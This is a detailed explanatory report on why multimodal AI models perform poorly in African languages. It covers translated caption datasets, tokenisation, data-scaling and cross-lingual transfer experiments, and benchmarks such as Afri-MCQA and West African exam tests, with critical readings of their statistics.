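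Translated captions also keep the English captioner's choice of what to mention. If one of the photos did show a Yoruba woman dressed for a wedding, an English caption might mention her colourful headscarf, and the translation would mention a headscarf too. A Yoruba writer would probably call it a *gèlè* and might mention the occasion. Sometimes the English lacks information that the other language needs. Yoruba has everyday words for an older sibling (*ẹ̀gbọ́n*) and a younger one (*àbúrò*), so software translating "a boy and his brother" has to guess which boy is older or avoid specifying it. Someone looking at the photo could usually see which boy was older.

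AfriCaption acknowledges that its dataset lacks cultural awareness and calls for speakers to help refine the captions. It also describes the imperfect captions as a realistic testbed for models. This is less convincing because, although training data can tolerate a good deal of noise, a test needs correct answers. If the reference caption has *teku*, a model that correctly writes *kwale-kwale* (a canoe) loses marks.

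### The case for translating anyway

Without machine-translated captions, Chokwe, Kimbundu and Luba-Kasai would usually have no captioned photos at all. The pipeline needs little money and few staff. Much of everyday life looks alike across countries, so "Women walking down the street" is a useful caption in Hausa even if the photo was taken in Ohio. Developers also use machine translation to turn web captions into English for training and to translate users' questions as they arrive.

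Translated captions can also be a first draft for people to correct. For *Bornon* (2021), a Bengali team ran all 40,455 Flickr8k captions through Google Translate, then checked each one by hand and corrected the errors. AfriCaption has one caption per photo, so checking it would take less work. At half a minute each, a speaker could read 8,000 captions in about 67 hours, less than two working weeks per language. Corrections would take longer, and finding reviewers for the smallest languages may be the hardest part.

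The translators are improving too. Using only English text, Attia and Fikri raised the score of the smaller of their two NLLB models on Dyula from a very low 18.0 to 22.5. General-purpose models have improved more. Skorobogat and colleagues translated texts through chains of four languages and back to English. One chain was Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and another included Quechua and Guarani. Across the two chains, 59.2% of the texts were still acceptable after translation by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 32.0% for the next-best model. A single translation into Hausa is much easier than either chain, so a team that rebuilt AfriCaption today could expect much better captions than NLLB, a 2022 model, produced.

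AfriCaption's rule for replacing old captions is meant to take advantage of improvements in machine translation, but it could favor worse translators if it scores captions by translating them back into English. A natural Yoruba caption often comes back worded differently from the original English, while a stiff word-for-word one comes back almost unchanged. Having a few speakers choose between the old and new captions for a hundred photos would be a better way to decide.

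## How thin data becomes weak performance

A Yoruba caption affects a model only during training, when the model's parameters shift a little to fit it, whether the caption comes from a web page, a paid writer or translation software. A language with few captions causes few of these shifts.

### A batch of three pairs

When a matching model compares a batch of photos and captions, the contrastive loss turns the comparisons into a number that training tries to reduce. For photo i, it is:

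loss(i) = −ln [ e^(s(i,i)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(s(i,j)/τ) ]

In this formula, s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between photo i and caption j, so s(i,i) is the score of the right caption. The sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The temperature, τ, is a small number that controls how sharply the formula separates high scores from middling ones. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. Its negative logarithm is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, and rises as the probability falls. Training also calculates the loss the other way round, for each caption against all the photos, and averages the two. (Google's SigLIP models use a variant that makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each combination.)

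Suppose a batch has a photo of a bus and a photo of a goat, both with English captions, and a photo of amala with a Yoruba caption. The model has trained on so little Yoruba that the Yoruba caption's embedding is equally close to all three photos.

| | "A red bus" | "A goat by a wall" | Yoruba caption for the amala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the bus | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Photo of the goat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
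| Photo of the amala | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With τ at 0.2, the bus photo's three scores become 4, 1 and 2. The right caption gets a probability of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e²), or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. The same steps give the other losses.

| Pair | Loss, photo against captions | Loss, caption against photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, English | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Goat, English | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
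| Amala, Yoruba | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.65 |

The Yoruba pair produces three-quarters of the loss, so this batch mostly moves the Yoruba caption towards the image of the amala and away from those of the bus and the goat. The correction is strong but seldom happens. Wang and colleagues trained on batches of about 32,000 pairs. At the language shares in their data, a batch has roughly 11,000 English pairs and 15 Swahili ones. If the ratio of Yoruba to Swahili is the same as in mOSCAR, it has one or two Yoruba pairs. The Yoruba word for a goat, *ewúrẹ́*, might not appear for hundreds of batches, while each batch adjusts the same parameters to suit English, Japanese and Spanish.

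The shortage has a similar effect on models that write about photos. When a model has few Yoruba sentences to predict, training makes few corrections to its Yoruba.

### Words in pieces

Before a caption reaches the model, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, using a fixed list of common words and fragments. Frequent English words usually have their own entries, while words from languages that are rarer in the training data are broken into pieces. The Swahili word *paka* ("cat") might become "pak" and "a", which appear mostly inside words from other languages. The model then has to learn from a few examples that the two together mean "cat". Inconsistent tone marks make this worse for Yoruba, because they divide an already small number of examples among several spellings.

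In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that two image-text matching models from 2025, Meta's MetaCLIP-2 and Google's SigLIP-2, needed for the same 1,012 sentences in several languages. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu needed 19% to 44% more tokens than English in MetaCLIP-2, and 59% to 183% more in SigLIP-2.

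Extra tokens can push a caption past the model's length limit, but this happened to at most 0.3% of the test captions in any language. Splitting also doesn't explain all of the weakness. German needed 31% more tokens than English in SigLIP-2, a smaller increase than for any of the five low-resource languages, yet the model did about as badly in German as in Hindi. Retraining part of the model raised its German score by ten points without any change to the tokeniser.

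Amharic may suffer more because of its script. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but did much worse at translating into Amharic. They suspect the tokeniser is the cause but didn't test this.

### Where the Swahili caption goes wrong

In a matching model, a photo's embedding is the same whatever language the caption is in, so a gap between languages on the same photos must come from the text side. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* used this to study 13 languages. Using 210 road scenes and 11 words, such as "bus" and "bicycle", the paper mapped which parts of each photo the model matched with each word, then measured how much the area for, say, the Basque word overlapped with the area for the English one.

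The overlap was lower for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish than for the better-covered languages. Yet in the larger of the two models tested, the strongest match in the photo was, on average across languages, about 94% as strong as in English. The model matched words to the wrong part of the scene almost as strongly as it matched English words to the right part, so the strength of the match would not have revealed the errors. The larger model did better than the smaller one in Arabic and worse in Basque and Luxembourgish. The paper concludes that word-splitting caused the Arabic errors and thin data caused those in Basque and Luxembourgish, but three languages are limited evidence for that.

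Han and colleagues examined the text encoder, the part of a model that turns a caption into an embedding. They used 1,000 photos from *Crossmodal-3600*. For each photo, the model ranked all the captions in one language, and the answer counted as correct if the photo's own caption came first. MetaCLIP-2 got 69.4% right in English and 22.1% in Swahili. SigLIP-2 got 66.1% right in English and 12.4% in Swahili.

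The researchers first tested whether information about a caption's language was crowding out its meaning in the final embedding. A simple classifier could tell from the embedding alone which of 13 languages a caption was in, more than 99% of the time. After the researchers deleted the language information, the classifier did no better than guessing, but MetaCLIP-2's average accuracy in the five low-resource languages barely changed, going from 44.1% to 43.0%. Deleting the same amount of random information had about the same effect.

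MetaCLIP-2's text encoder has 24 blocks, and each one recalculates a list of numbers for every token. The list for the token that marks the end of the caption gradually becomes a summary of the whole caption, which the model turns into the embedding. In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the Swahili caption's summary after the 21st block with the summary of a caption in another language for the same photo.

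| Summary used for the Swahili captions | Accuracy in MetaCLIP-2 |
|---|---|
| Their own | 22.1% |
| English caption's | 69.1% |
| French caption's | 78.7% |
| Average of six well-covered languages | 88.0% |

Using the summary of a random English caption lowered average accuracy in the five low-resource languages to 7.7%, worse than doing nothing. So the gain came from the content of the matching caption and not just from the numbers looking English.

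This shows that the last three blocks and the image side work well when they receive a good summary. It is weaker evidence about where the failure starts, because a summary taken so late is already close to a finished English embedding. Two other results are better evidence for that. The low-resource summaries differed from the English ones from the first block measured, and stayed further from them than the summaries of well-covered languages did. Replacing the summary after four blocks raised average accuracy in the low-resource languages by just 1.4 points, probably because the later blocks kept using the other Swahili tokens. The failure therefore seems to begin early in the text encoder and affect the whole caption.

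Han and colleagues then tried to repair the models using only text. They had the language model GLM-5.1 translate a million English captions into the other ten languages, and used the captions to retrain only the first four blocks of MetaCLIP-2's text encoder (three in SigLIP-2). Accuracy in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 42.1% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 12.4% to 35.7% in SigLIP-2, and English accuracy also improved slightly.

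Swahili, the only African language in the experiment, still trailed English by 30 points in MetaCLIP-2. The result is still good news for languages with a decent translator, because translated text is much cheaper than new captioned photos. It offers less to other languages. The team left Maori out because translations by GLM-5.1 and by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both failed its quality check, and translations into many African languages might fail too.

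### Ten times more data

Wang and colleagues tested whether more data helps by training models on random samples of one billion and ten billion pairs and on all 100 billion. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smaller samples saw each pair many times. The table gives results for the largest model on all 3,600 photos in *Crossmodal-3600*, a harder test than choosing among captions for 1,000 photos. The Swahili pair counts are estimates based on Swahili's share of pages.

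| Training data | Swahili pairs | Swahili | Telugu | Maori | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 460,000 | 11.1% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% |
| 10 billion pairs | 4.6 million | 23.1% | 26.9% | 1.1% | 48.6% |
| 100 billion pairs | 46 million | 25.9% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 50.4% |

The first tenfold increase in data doubled accuracy in Swahili, and the second added less than three points. The smallest of the three model sizes gained nothing in Swahili from the second increase, so a model small enough to run on a phone may benefit less from a bigger crawl.

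Performance in Maori, which accounts for 0.001% of pages, stayed poor. At that share, the full dataset would have about a million Maori image-text pairs. In mOSCAR, 15 of the 27 African languages have less than a tenth as many documents as Swahili, and models would probably perform about as badly in the smallest, such as Twi and Bemba, as in Maori.

In another experiment, on the middle-sized model, Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven low-resource languages in training to 1% each by repeating their pairs. For Swahili, this was about a 22-fold increase.

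| Training data | Swahili at its natural share | Swahili raised to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 10.1% | 24.9% |
| 10 billion pairs | 18.7% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion pairs | 20.5% | 34.2% |

Repeating the 460,000 Swahili pairs in the smallest dataset gave better results than using 46 million different pairs at their natural share. With 100 billion pairs, this repetition lowered scores in well-covered languages by only about 0.3 points on average. Developers could therefore improve Swahili performance considerably by using the data they already have more often. More pairs would improve it further, since accuracy at the 1% share rose from 24.9% to 34.2% as the dataset grew.

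Repetition didn't help every language. Accuracy in Hindi stayed at about 36.5% with the full dataset, although its share nearly quadrupled.

### Help from better-covered languages

A model can also learn about a language from other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Zulu and Xhosa share many words and word parts, so Xhosa captions can improve a model's Zulu. Unrelated languages can help too, because the model uses many of the same parameters for all of them. To test for transfer, researchers often train a model on a task in English and then try it in other languages. Manea and Libovický point out that transfer relies on the model representing a concept in much the same way across languages, which is in tension with adapting to each culture. A model that learns "wedding" from English captions may also associate the Yoruba word with a white dress.

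In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied transfer while keeping the amount of training data fixed. They connected Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft language model, to an image encoder and trained it on 770,000 examples of tasks such as answering questions about photos. Half of the examples that could be translated stayed in English. They used Meta's NLLB to translate the rest, split equally among the other languages, and increased the number of languages from one training run to the next. With 99 languages, each got only about 3,100 examples.

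The team sorted languages by the same scale that puts Yoruba in class 2 and averaged the scores over 13 tasks. The last column gives the share of photo captions the model wrote in the requested language.

| Languages besides English | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | English score | Right language, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 30.4 | 53.6 | 0.2% |
| 6, all class 5 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 53.7 | 36.1% |
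| 52, classes 3 to 5 | 17.7 | 31.4 | 52.7 | 84.4% |
| 69, classes 2 to 5 | 17.0 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 99.0% |
| 99, classes 1 to 5 | 19.3 | 32.6 | 52.6 | 98.2% |

Swahili seems to be the only class 2 language in the captioning test, so the last column probably covers only Swahili. If so, a model with no Swahili in this training wrote 84% of its Swahili captions in Swahili, because it had learned from 52 other languages to reply in the language of the request. Adding languages lowered the English score only slightly, to 51.5 at its lowest, with 24 added languages.

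Understanding improved much less. On tasks where the language of the answer made no difference, the class 2 score rose only from 32.5 to 34.3 with all 99 languages. A few thousand examples can teach a model to reply in Igbo, but its vocabulary depends on the text its language model was trained on earlier.

Class 1 and class 2 languages also did best when a quarter of the training examples were in English. At 90% English, the class 1 score fell from 19.7 to 15.9. At 1%, the class 2 score fell from 35.5 to 30.3, perhaps because nearly all the training text was then machine translated. The team also tried a preliminary round of training on 1.3 million detailed captions. English captions alone barely helped the lowest classes, but translating half of them raised the class 2 score from 33.3 to 39.5.

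Reading text inside pictures was harder for the model. With about 5,000 artificial examples per language, it quickly learned to read languages written in the Latin alphabet, but not those in other scripts. Models meant to read road signs in Amharic or Tigrinya, which don't use the Latin alphabet, could have the same problem.

### Photos from Africa, captions from elsewhere

An older experiment found that data in languages other than English can help a model recognise African scenes. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Filtering models tend to favour English captions, so the team translated every caption into English with NLLB before filtering, which kept more pairs from other languages. They then trained a small matching model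 on the filtered pairs.

Researchers used GeoDE, a set of photos of common objects from six world regions with English labels, to test a model trained on translated captions. Its accuracy was 4.2% higher on average than that of a model trained on the untranslated captions, and 5.5% higher on the photos from Africa, the largest gain of any region. This surprised the team, because African languages made up only a small part of the data and more European captions than African ones passed the filter. One possible explanation is that many photos of African life appear on pages in French or Portuguese.

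The improvement depended on filtering again after translation. Keeping the original selection of images and only swapping in the translated captions made results worse.

Developers have since moved on to models like MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which train on captions in many languages without translating them first, but the problem with filters remains. Wang and colleagues compared five billion unfiltered English pairs with five billion selected by CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 matching model. The selected pairs gave slightly better results on standard Western tests (77.9% against 76.8%) and clearly worse results on tests with photos from around the world (45.0% against 50.5%).

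The remaining gap between African and European photos of everyday objects is small. Wang and colleagues' largest model correctly identified 93.6% of GeoDE's African photos and 96.3% of its European ones. The gap between languages is many times larger, which fits the evidence that the main failure is on the text side. But GeoDE shows common objects, and a model that recognises a chair in Lagos may have had no training images of local foods such as amala.

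### Asking in English instead

If a model handles English much better than Hausa, an app can translate the user's question into English, send it to the model, and translate the answer back. This requires no new training, and it works best when the question is simple and the answer is a common word.

Futeral and colleagues tested the first half of this with the demonstration model they trained on mOSCAR. They ran it on questions in the original languages, and again after translating the tests into English with Google Translate. The scores below are for prompts with 16 worked examples.

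| Test | Task | Original languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGQA | Questions about photos | 35.2 | 37.8 |
| XVNLI | Does a statement fit a photo? | 34.9 | 38.0 |
| MaRVL | True or false, about two photos | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| MaXM | Questions about photos | 27.5 | 11.5 |

The paper attributes the gains to the model's language component, Gemma-2B, being far better in English. It doesn't explain the collapse on MaXM. One likely cause is that MaXM's answers are short free text, and a single word translated without context often differs from the word the model gives.

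The comparison provides almost no evidence about African languages. Swahili appears only in MaRVL, where the model did no better than guessing, and the other tests include no African language. The model is also small and dates from 2024. Translation has less room to improve results for newer models that do about as well in Yoruba as in English, like Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Afri-MCQA*.

Translating questions into English also causes errors that a better language model won't fix. The translator usually doesn't see the photo, so if someone photographs a broken hoe and types the Yoruba word *ọkọ́* (hoe) without its tone marks, the English question could be about a husband or a car. Text in the picture isn't translated, so the model gets a question in English about a medicine label that is still in Swahili.

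Translation quality also varies a lot, and translating answers back into the user's language is the harder direction. Azime and colleagues found that translating into African languages was especially difficult for the models they compared. Their questionnaire respondents said they used Google Translate most, but often doubted how well it worked. If the answer isn't translated back, the user may just get English. GPT-4o often replied in English or failed to respond when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara.

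### Why the correlation doesn't prove the cause

Azime and colleagues also checked whether models do better in African languages that have more data. For 14 languages, they compared the amount of text in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, with GPT-4o's scores relative to English. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili, which has the most text of the 14, scored highest, and low-resource languages such as Wolof scored lowest.

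They urge caution because the correlation covers only 14 languages. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.64 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. The tests also used no images, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in the matching models. The smaller a language's share of the pages in WebLI-100B, the further its captions were from the English ones in the early blocks of the text encoder. The correlation was −0.88 for MetaCLIP-2 and −0.64 for SigLIP-2. With only ten languages, the SigLIP-2 correlation could be chance. The shares also come from Google's dataset, while Meta trained MetaCLIP-2 on different data.

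Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that a lack of data causes weak performance, because languages with little data tend to have other disadvantages. Their web pages may be of lower quality, and tokenisers split their words into more pieces. The tests can also be faulty. Gemini 2.0 translated into Yoruba about as badly as into Wolof, and Azime and colleagues blame known errors in the Yoruba part of the test. The data counts rely on language identification, so mislabelled pages distort them.

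Scores in different languages may not be comparable. English has about ten times as many pages as French in WebLI-100B, yet on *Crossmodal-3600*, MetaCLIP-2 got 84.4% right with French captions and 69.4% with English ones. The French captions may be more specific and so easier to match with the right photo. Manea and Libovický warn that scores on tests like *Crossmodal-3600* are never directly comparable across languages.

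Experiments that change one thing at a time provide better evidence. When Wang and colleagues raised Swahili's share of the training data to 1%, accuracy on the same test rose from 20.5% to 34.2%. This is strong evidence that a shortage of Swahili examples was limiting the model's accuracy.

Their results also suggest that the shortage of data only partly explains weak performance. In the ten-billion-pair dataset, Hebrew had about 24 million pairs, and the middle-sized model got 60.6% right in Hebrew. In the largest dataset, Swahili had about 46 million pairs, and training at the 1% share used them roughly a billion times, four times as often as the Hebrew pairs. Accuracy in Swahili was still only 34.2%.

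Part of the difference may come from the test, because raters gave its Swahili captions the lowest marks of any language. Part may come from the training data. Wang and colleagues took each page's language from a label in the page's code, which websites can easily get wrong. If many of the 46 million "Swahili" pairs are really English or gibberish, the model had many fewer Swahili pairs to learn from. Swahili speakers could check a few hundred of the training captions in a day or two, but only Google could arrange it, because the company hasn't released the data.

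## How models perform for speakers of African languages

A high score on *Crossmodal-3600* shows that a model can match Swahili captions with photos, most of them taken outside Africa, but not that it could answer a question in Hausa about a photo from a market in Kano. Testing that ability requires African photos and questions written by speakers of the language, and few tests have both.

### A handful of tests

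Before 2026, the main tests with African-language questions about images were HaVQA, CVQA, M5 and *WorldCuisines*. HaVQA, which Shantipriya Parida and colleagues released in 2023, has several thousand questions in Hausa, but its photos come from the same English-language collection as those in *Hausa Visual Genome*. For CVQA (2024), people wrote questions about their own cultures. M5 (2024) combines several kinds of image task. Tonja and colleagues counted what each test offers.

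| Test | African languages | African countries | Questions per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaVQA | 1 | 1 | 6,200 |
| CVQA | 5 | 4 | 200 |
| M5 | 4 | 4 | – |
| *WorldCuisines* | 1 | 1 | – |
| *Afri-MCQA* | 15 | 12 | 500 |

With 200 questions per language, chance can move a score of 50% by about seven points either way, so CVQA can detect only large differences between models in any one language. ALM-bench (2025) covers 100 languages, including some African ones, but language models wrote many of its questions and the images come from the web.

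Text-only tests cover many more African languages than image tests do. *AfroBench* (2025) combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages, more than four times as many languages as the broadest image test.

### How the team made Afri-MCQA

Tonja and colleagues hired a native speaker for each language through Upwork, a freelancing website. Each had to live in a country where people speak the language and be fluent in English. After training, each writer submitted 50 trial questions, and those who passed wrote the other 450 or so. A second experienced speaker of each language checked every item.

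The annotators preferably used their own photos, and otherwise openly licensed ones from sites such as Flickr and Wikimedia Commons. They wrote up to three questions per photo, each with a right answer and three believable wrong ones, in their own language and in English. They also recorded themselves reading everything aloud in both languages, except that Zulu and Sesotho have no English recordings. The recordings include about 31 hours of speech in African languages and 27 hours of English in African accents.

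The questions cover ten subjects, including food, clothing, landmarks, brands and public figures, and they vary a lot in how much local knowledge they require. One Twi question is about which region of Ghana has a certain canopy walkway. Another is about what sound a pictured animal makes, and the correct answer is "woof woof".

The version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language technology conference, covers 15 languages and 12 countries, with about 7,500 question pairs. MBZUAI announced 16 languages, 13 countries and roughly 8,000 pairs the same month, but the announcement's total of 392 million speakers is the sum for the 15 published languages. The extra material may have been added later, but all the published scores are for the 15.

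### Written questions

The team tested seven models. Six are open-weight, with two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Google's Gemma 3n and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Omni. The seventh is Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Each model received the photo, the question and the name of the country.

In the multiple-choice format, the model being tested picked one of four options. In the open format, it wrote a word or short phrase, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the answer was right. Bilingual speakers checked 50 random questions per language in eight of the languages and saw the same trends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 15 languages.

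| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, native | Open, English | Open, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 43.4 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 2.7 |

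(The paper gives 8.6 for the larger Qwen model's open answers in English, but its scores for the 15 languages average 14.8. A few other figures also look like typing errors, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.)

Gemini's score falls from 79% on multiple choice to 38% without the options. Guessing explains only part of the gap, because if Gemini could answer 38% of the questions unaided and guessed blindly at the rest, it would score about 53% on multiple choice. Options also help a model with partial knowledge, which can rule some out or recognise a name it would not have produced. The open format may also be too harsh, since a photo can have several reasonable descriptions. Some questions require identifying a person, and a model trained not to identify people from their faces would fail those for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

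For everyday use, the open format is the more realistic one. Nobody who photographs an unfamiliar plant supplies four possible names for it.

### What the averages hide

On multiple-choice questions asked in native languages, Gemini scored highest in Kikuyu (85%) and Setswana (84%), which mOSCAR lacks entirely. It scored only 66% in Somali, which has the second most documents in mOSCAR of any African language, after Swahili. The amount of data may still matter, because the questions were not equally hard. A different person wrote them for each language, and some wrote harder ones. When the Kikuyu and Somali questions were both in English, Gemini still did better on the Kikuyu ones, by 88% to 68%.

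It is safer to compare scores on the same questions in English and in native languages. Gemini scored 2.4 points lower on average in the native languages, mostly because of Sesotho, where its score fell from 88% to 65%. In the other 14 languages, the average drop was one point.

Even the drop in Sesotho is doubtful. All four Gemma models, from the smallest to the largest, got between 74% and 75% on the English version, their best result in any language. They got about 12% on the same questions without answer options. Something in the English options probably gives the answers away, which would make the English scores too high and the drop smaller than it looks.

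The Zulu results are also unstable. When the team left out the country's name, Gemini's score fell from 62% to 40% on the Zulu version but rose from 67% to 89% on the English version. There is no obvious reason why naming South Africa would help in one language and hurt in the other, so a technical fault seems more likely.

The open-weight models still scored lower than in English in almost every language. Gemma 3 27B dropped from 62% to 40% in Setswana, from 63% to 46% in Twi and from 55% to 44% in Yoruba. The two Gemma 3n models were exceptions in Amharic, where they did slightly better than in English. The 4B model also did better in Chichewa, by 53% to 43%, but its Chichewa score is identical to its Kinyarwanda score, so it may be a copying error.

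### Spoken questions

Only five of the models accept speech. On multiple-choice questions in English, Gemini got 82% and the Qwen models about half. In native languages, Gemini got 73%, and the other four models scored between 28% and 30%, barely better than guessing.

Gemini understands some languages much better in writing than in speech. It answered 79% of written Igbo questions correctly but only 57% of spoken ones. In Hausa, it did equally well on written and spoken questions.

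The paper reports that the smaller models scored 2% to 5% on open answers to spoken native-language queries, which matches its results for prompts that leave out the country. In another set of results, with the country included, the Gemma models scored around 14% and Gemini scored 66%, up from 32% without it. Those numbers are hard to believe, because naming the country raised Gemini's score on written questions by only about one point. The Qwen models scored around 3% in both sets, so "near zero" is a firmer result for them than for Gemma.

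Tonja and colleagues also tested recognising the language and transcribing the words, two steps that come before answering a spoken question. Gemini identified the language correctly 96% of the time, and the two Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time. Both Qwen scores are below the 6.7% expected from random guessing among 15 languages, though MBZUAI describes them as barely above chance. The Qwen models may often have named languages outside the 15.

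The team scored transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The open-weight models had rates from 85% to over 100%. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. A model that transcribes a question this badly can't answer it, even if it can identify the dish in the photo.

### Is the problem language or knowledge?

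A model could fail a Twi question because it processes Twi poorly or because it lacks information about Ghana. To separate these causes, the team ran two written tests that require little knowledge of African life. They come from *IrokoBench*, a set of tests that people translated into 17 African languages.

In AfriXNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "She still has yams to sell" contradicts "The trader sold all her yams by noon." AfriMMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Tonja and colleagues measured how many points each model lost when the test switched from English to African languages.

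| Model | AfriXNLI, English → native | AfriMMLU, English → native | *Afri-MCQA*, English → native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 → 76.3 | 94.0 → 83.5 | 78.7 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3 → 51.2 | 62.2 → 37.6 | 55.2 → 41.5 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 80.7 → 51.5 | 53.6 → 35.7 | 51.5 → 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1 → 34.3 | 73.8 → 36.1 | 49.8 → 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 65.7 → 36.7 | 65.8 → 34.7 | 50.7 → 31.0 |

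Scores drop by up to 47 points on the language tests and by at most 20 on *Afri-MCQA*. From this, the paper infers that poor language understanding is the main limitation, though it says the low English scores also show a cultural one.

That inference doesn't account for how far each score could fall. Guessing scores 25% on four options and 33% on three, so a weak model can't do much worse than that. On AfriXNLI, the larger Qwen model started 48 points above the guessing score and dropped 47. On *Afri-MCQA*, it started at 49.8%, only about 25 points above the guessing score, so its smaller drop there could not have been anywhere near 47 points, however badly it read the questions.

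One way to adjust for guessing is to subtract the guessing score from both results before calculating the percentage drop. On *Afri-MCQA*, the larger Qwen model's score falls from 24.8 points above guessing to 6.3, a drop of 75%.

| Model | Lost on AfriXNLI | Lost on AfriMMLU | Lost on *Afri-MCQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 60% | 66% | 45% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 62% | 62% | 42% |
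| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 90% | 76% | 77% |

The difference between AfriMMLU and *Afri-MCQA* disappears for the Qwen models but remains for Gemma and Gemini, where it has a simpler explanation than culture. A model that can't read a Twi question can still look at the photo and pick the option that fits. Sometimes it doesn't need Twi to read the options either. Of 73 Twi questions in the dataset, 16 have virtually the same four answers in Twi and English, because they are names of people, places, parties or television stations. A model that recognises the footballer Stephen Appiah will find his name spelled the same way in both.

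The drop on *Afri-MCQA* also can't measure missing cultural knowledge, because the photo and question stay the same and only the language changes. Missing knowledge has to show up in the English scores. For three models, most of the failures were already present in English. On open answers, Gemini got 62% wrong in English and about the same in native languages, while Gemma 3 27B got 80% wrong in English and 13 points more in native languages. On multiple choice, the larger Qwen model got 50% wrong in English and 18 points more in native languages.

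That suggests lack of knowledge is the bigger problem, but some of the English failures may come from badly written questions, unclear photos, or a judge rejecting reasonable answers. The paper includes no human scores, which would also fall short of 100%, and no matching questions about a country outside Africa, such as Poland, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's 62% is specific to Africa. Also, the more questions a model fails in English, the less its score can drop when they are asked in an African language.

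Models usually did well on AfriMMLU in the languages where they did well on AfriXNLI, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.88 for Gemma and Gemini. Neither test reliably predicted the *Afri-MCQA* scores, and the paper suggests that cultural and visual knowledge may matter as well. That may be true, but the correlations don't settle it, because the comparison seems to cover only nine or ten languages, and differences in difficulty between annotators' questions would obscure any relationship.

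The reason models do poorly in African languages probably depends on the model. Gemini reads these languages nearly as well as English, at least for short questions, and its main gap is factual knowledge. The Qwen models can barely read them and also lack the facts, so improving their Twi alone would raise their scores only to their poor English level.

### Exam papers in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa

In *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) tested a different skill, reading a printed page. They scanned secondary-school exam papers set by two West African examination boards between 2008 and 2024 and cropped each multiple-choice question into its own image. The papers in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa were exams on those languages as school subjects.

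Each model answered every question twice, once with instructions in English and once with instructions in the language of the exam. The table gives each model's better result. Students who were fluent in the languages, but not experts, answered the same questions.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 269 | 90.3% | 73.6% | 55.4% | – |
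| Hausa | 76 | 43.4% | 44.7% | 28.9% | 68.0% |
| Yoruba | 378 | 32.8% | 33.9% | 26.7% | 56.0% |
| Igbo | 114 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 23.7% | 52.3% |

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so their poor scores are not a guide to the results a student in Ibadan would get today.

The 57-point difference between GPT-4o's English and Yoruba scores also overstates the effect of language, because the questions are different. A Yoruba exam may require knowledge of Yoruba grammar and literature that an English exam doesn't. Past exam papers in the three Nigerian languages were almost impossible to find online, so the team bought them from bookshops or got them from students. English exam papers are easier to find, and the models may have trained on some of them, including the answers.

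The comparison with the students is better evidence because they answered the same questions as the models. The students beat the best model by 16 points in Igbo, 22 in Yoruba and 23 in Hausa. Their scores were also low, which shows that the exams are hard even for people who speak the language well.

*Challenging Multimodal LLMs* concludes that instructions in the exam's own language generally improve accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. With such instructions, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 30 to 33 in Hausa and from 31 to 33 in Igbo. Gemini did worse in Yoruba, with 112 correct answers when the instructions were in Yoruba and 128 when they were not.

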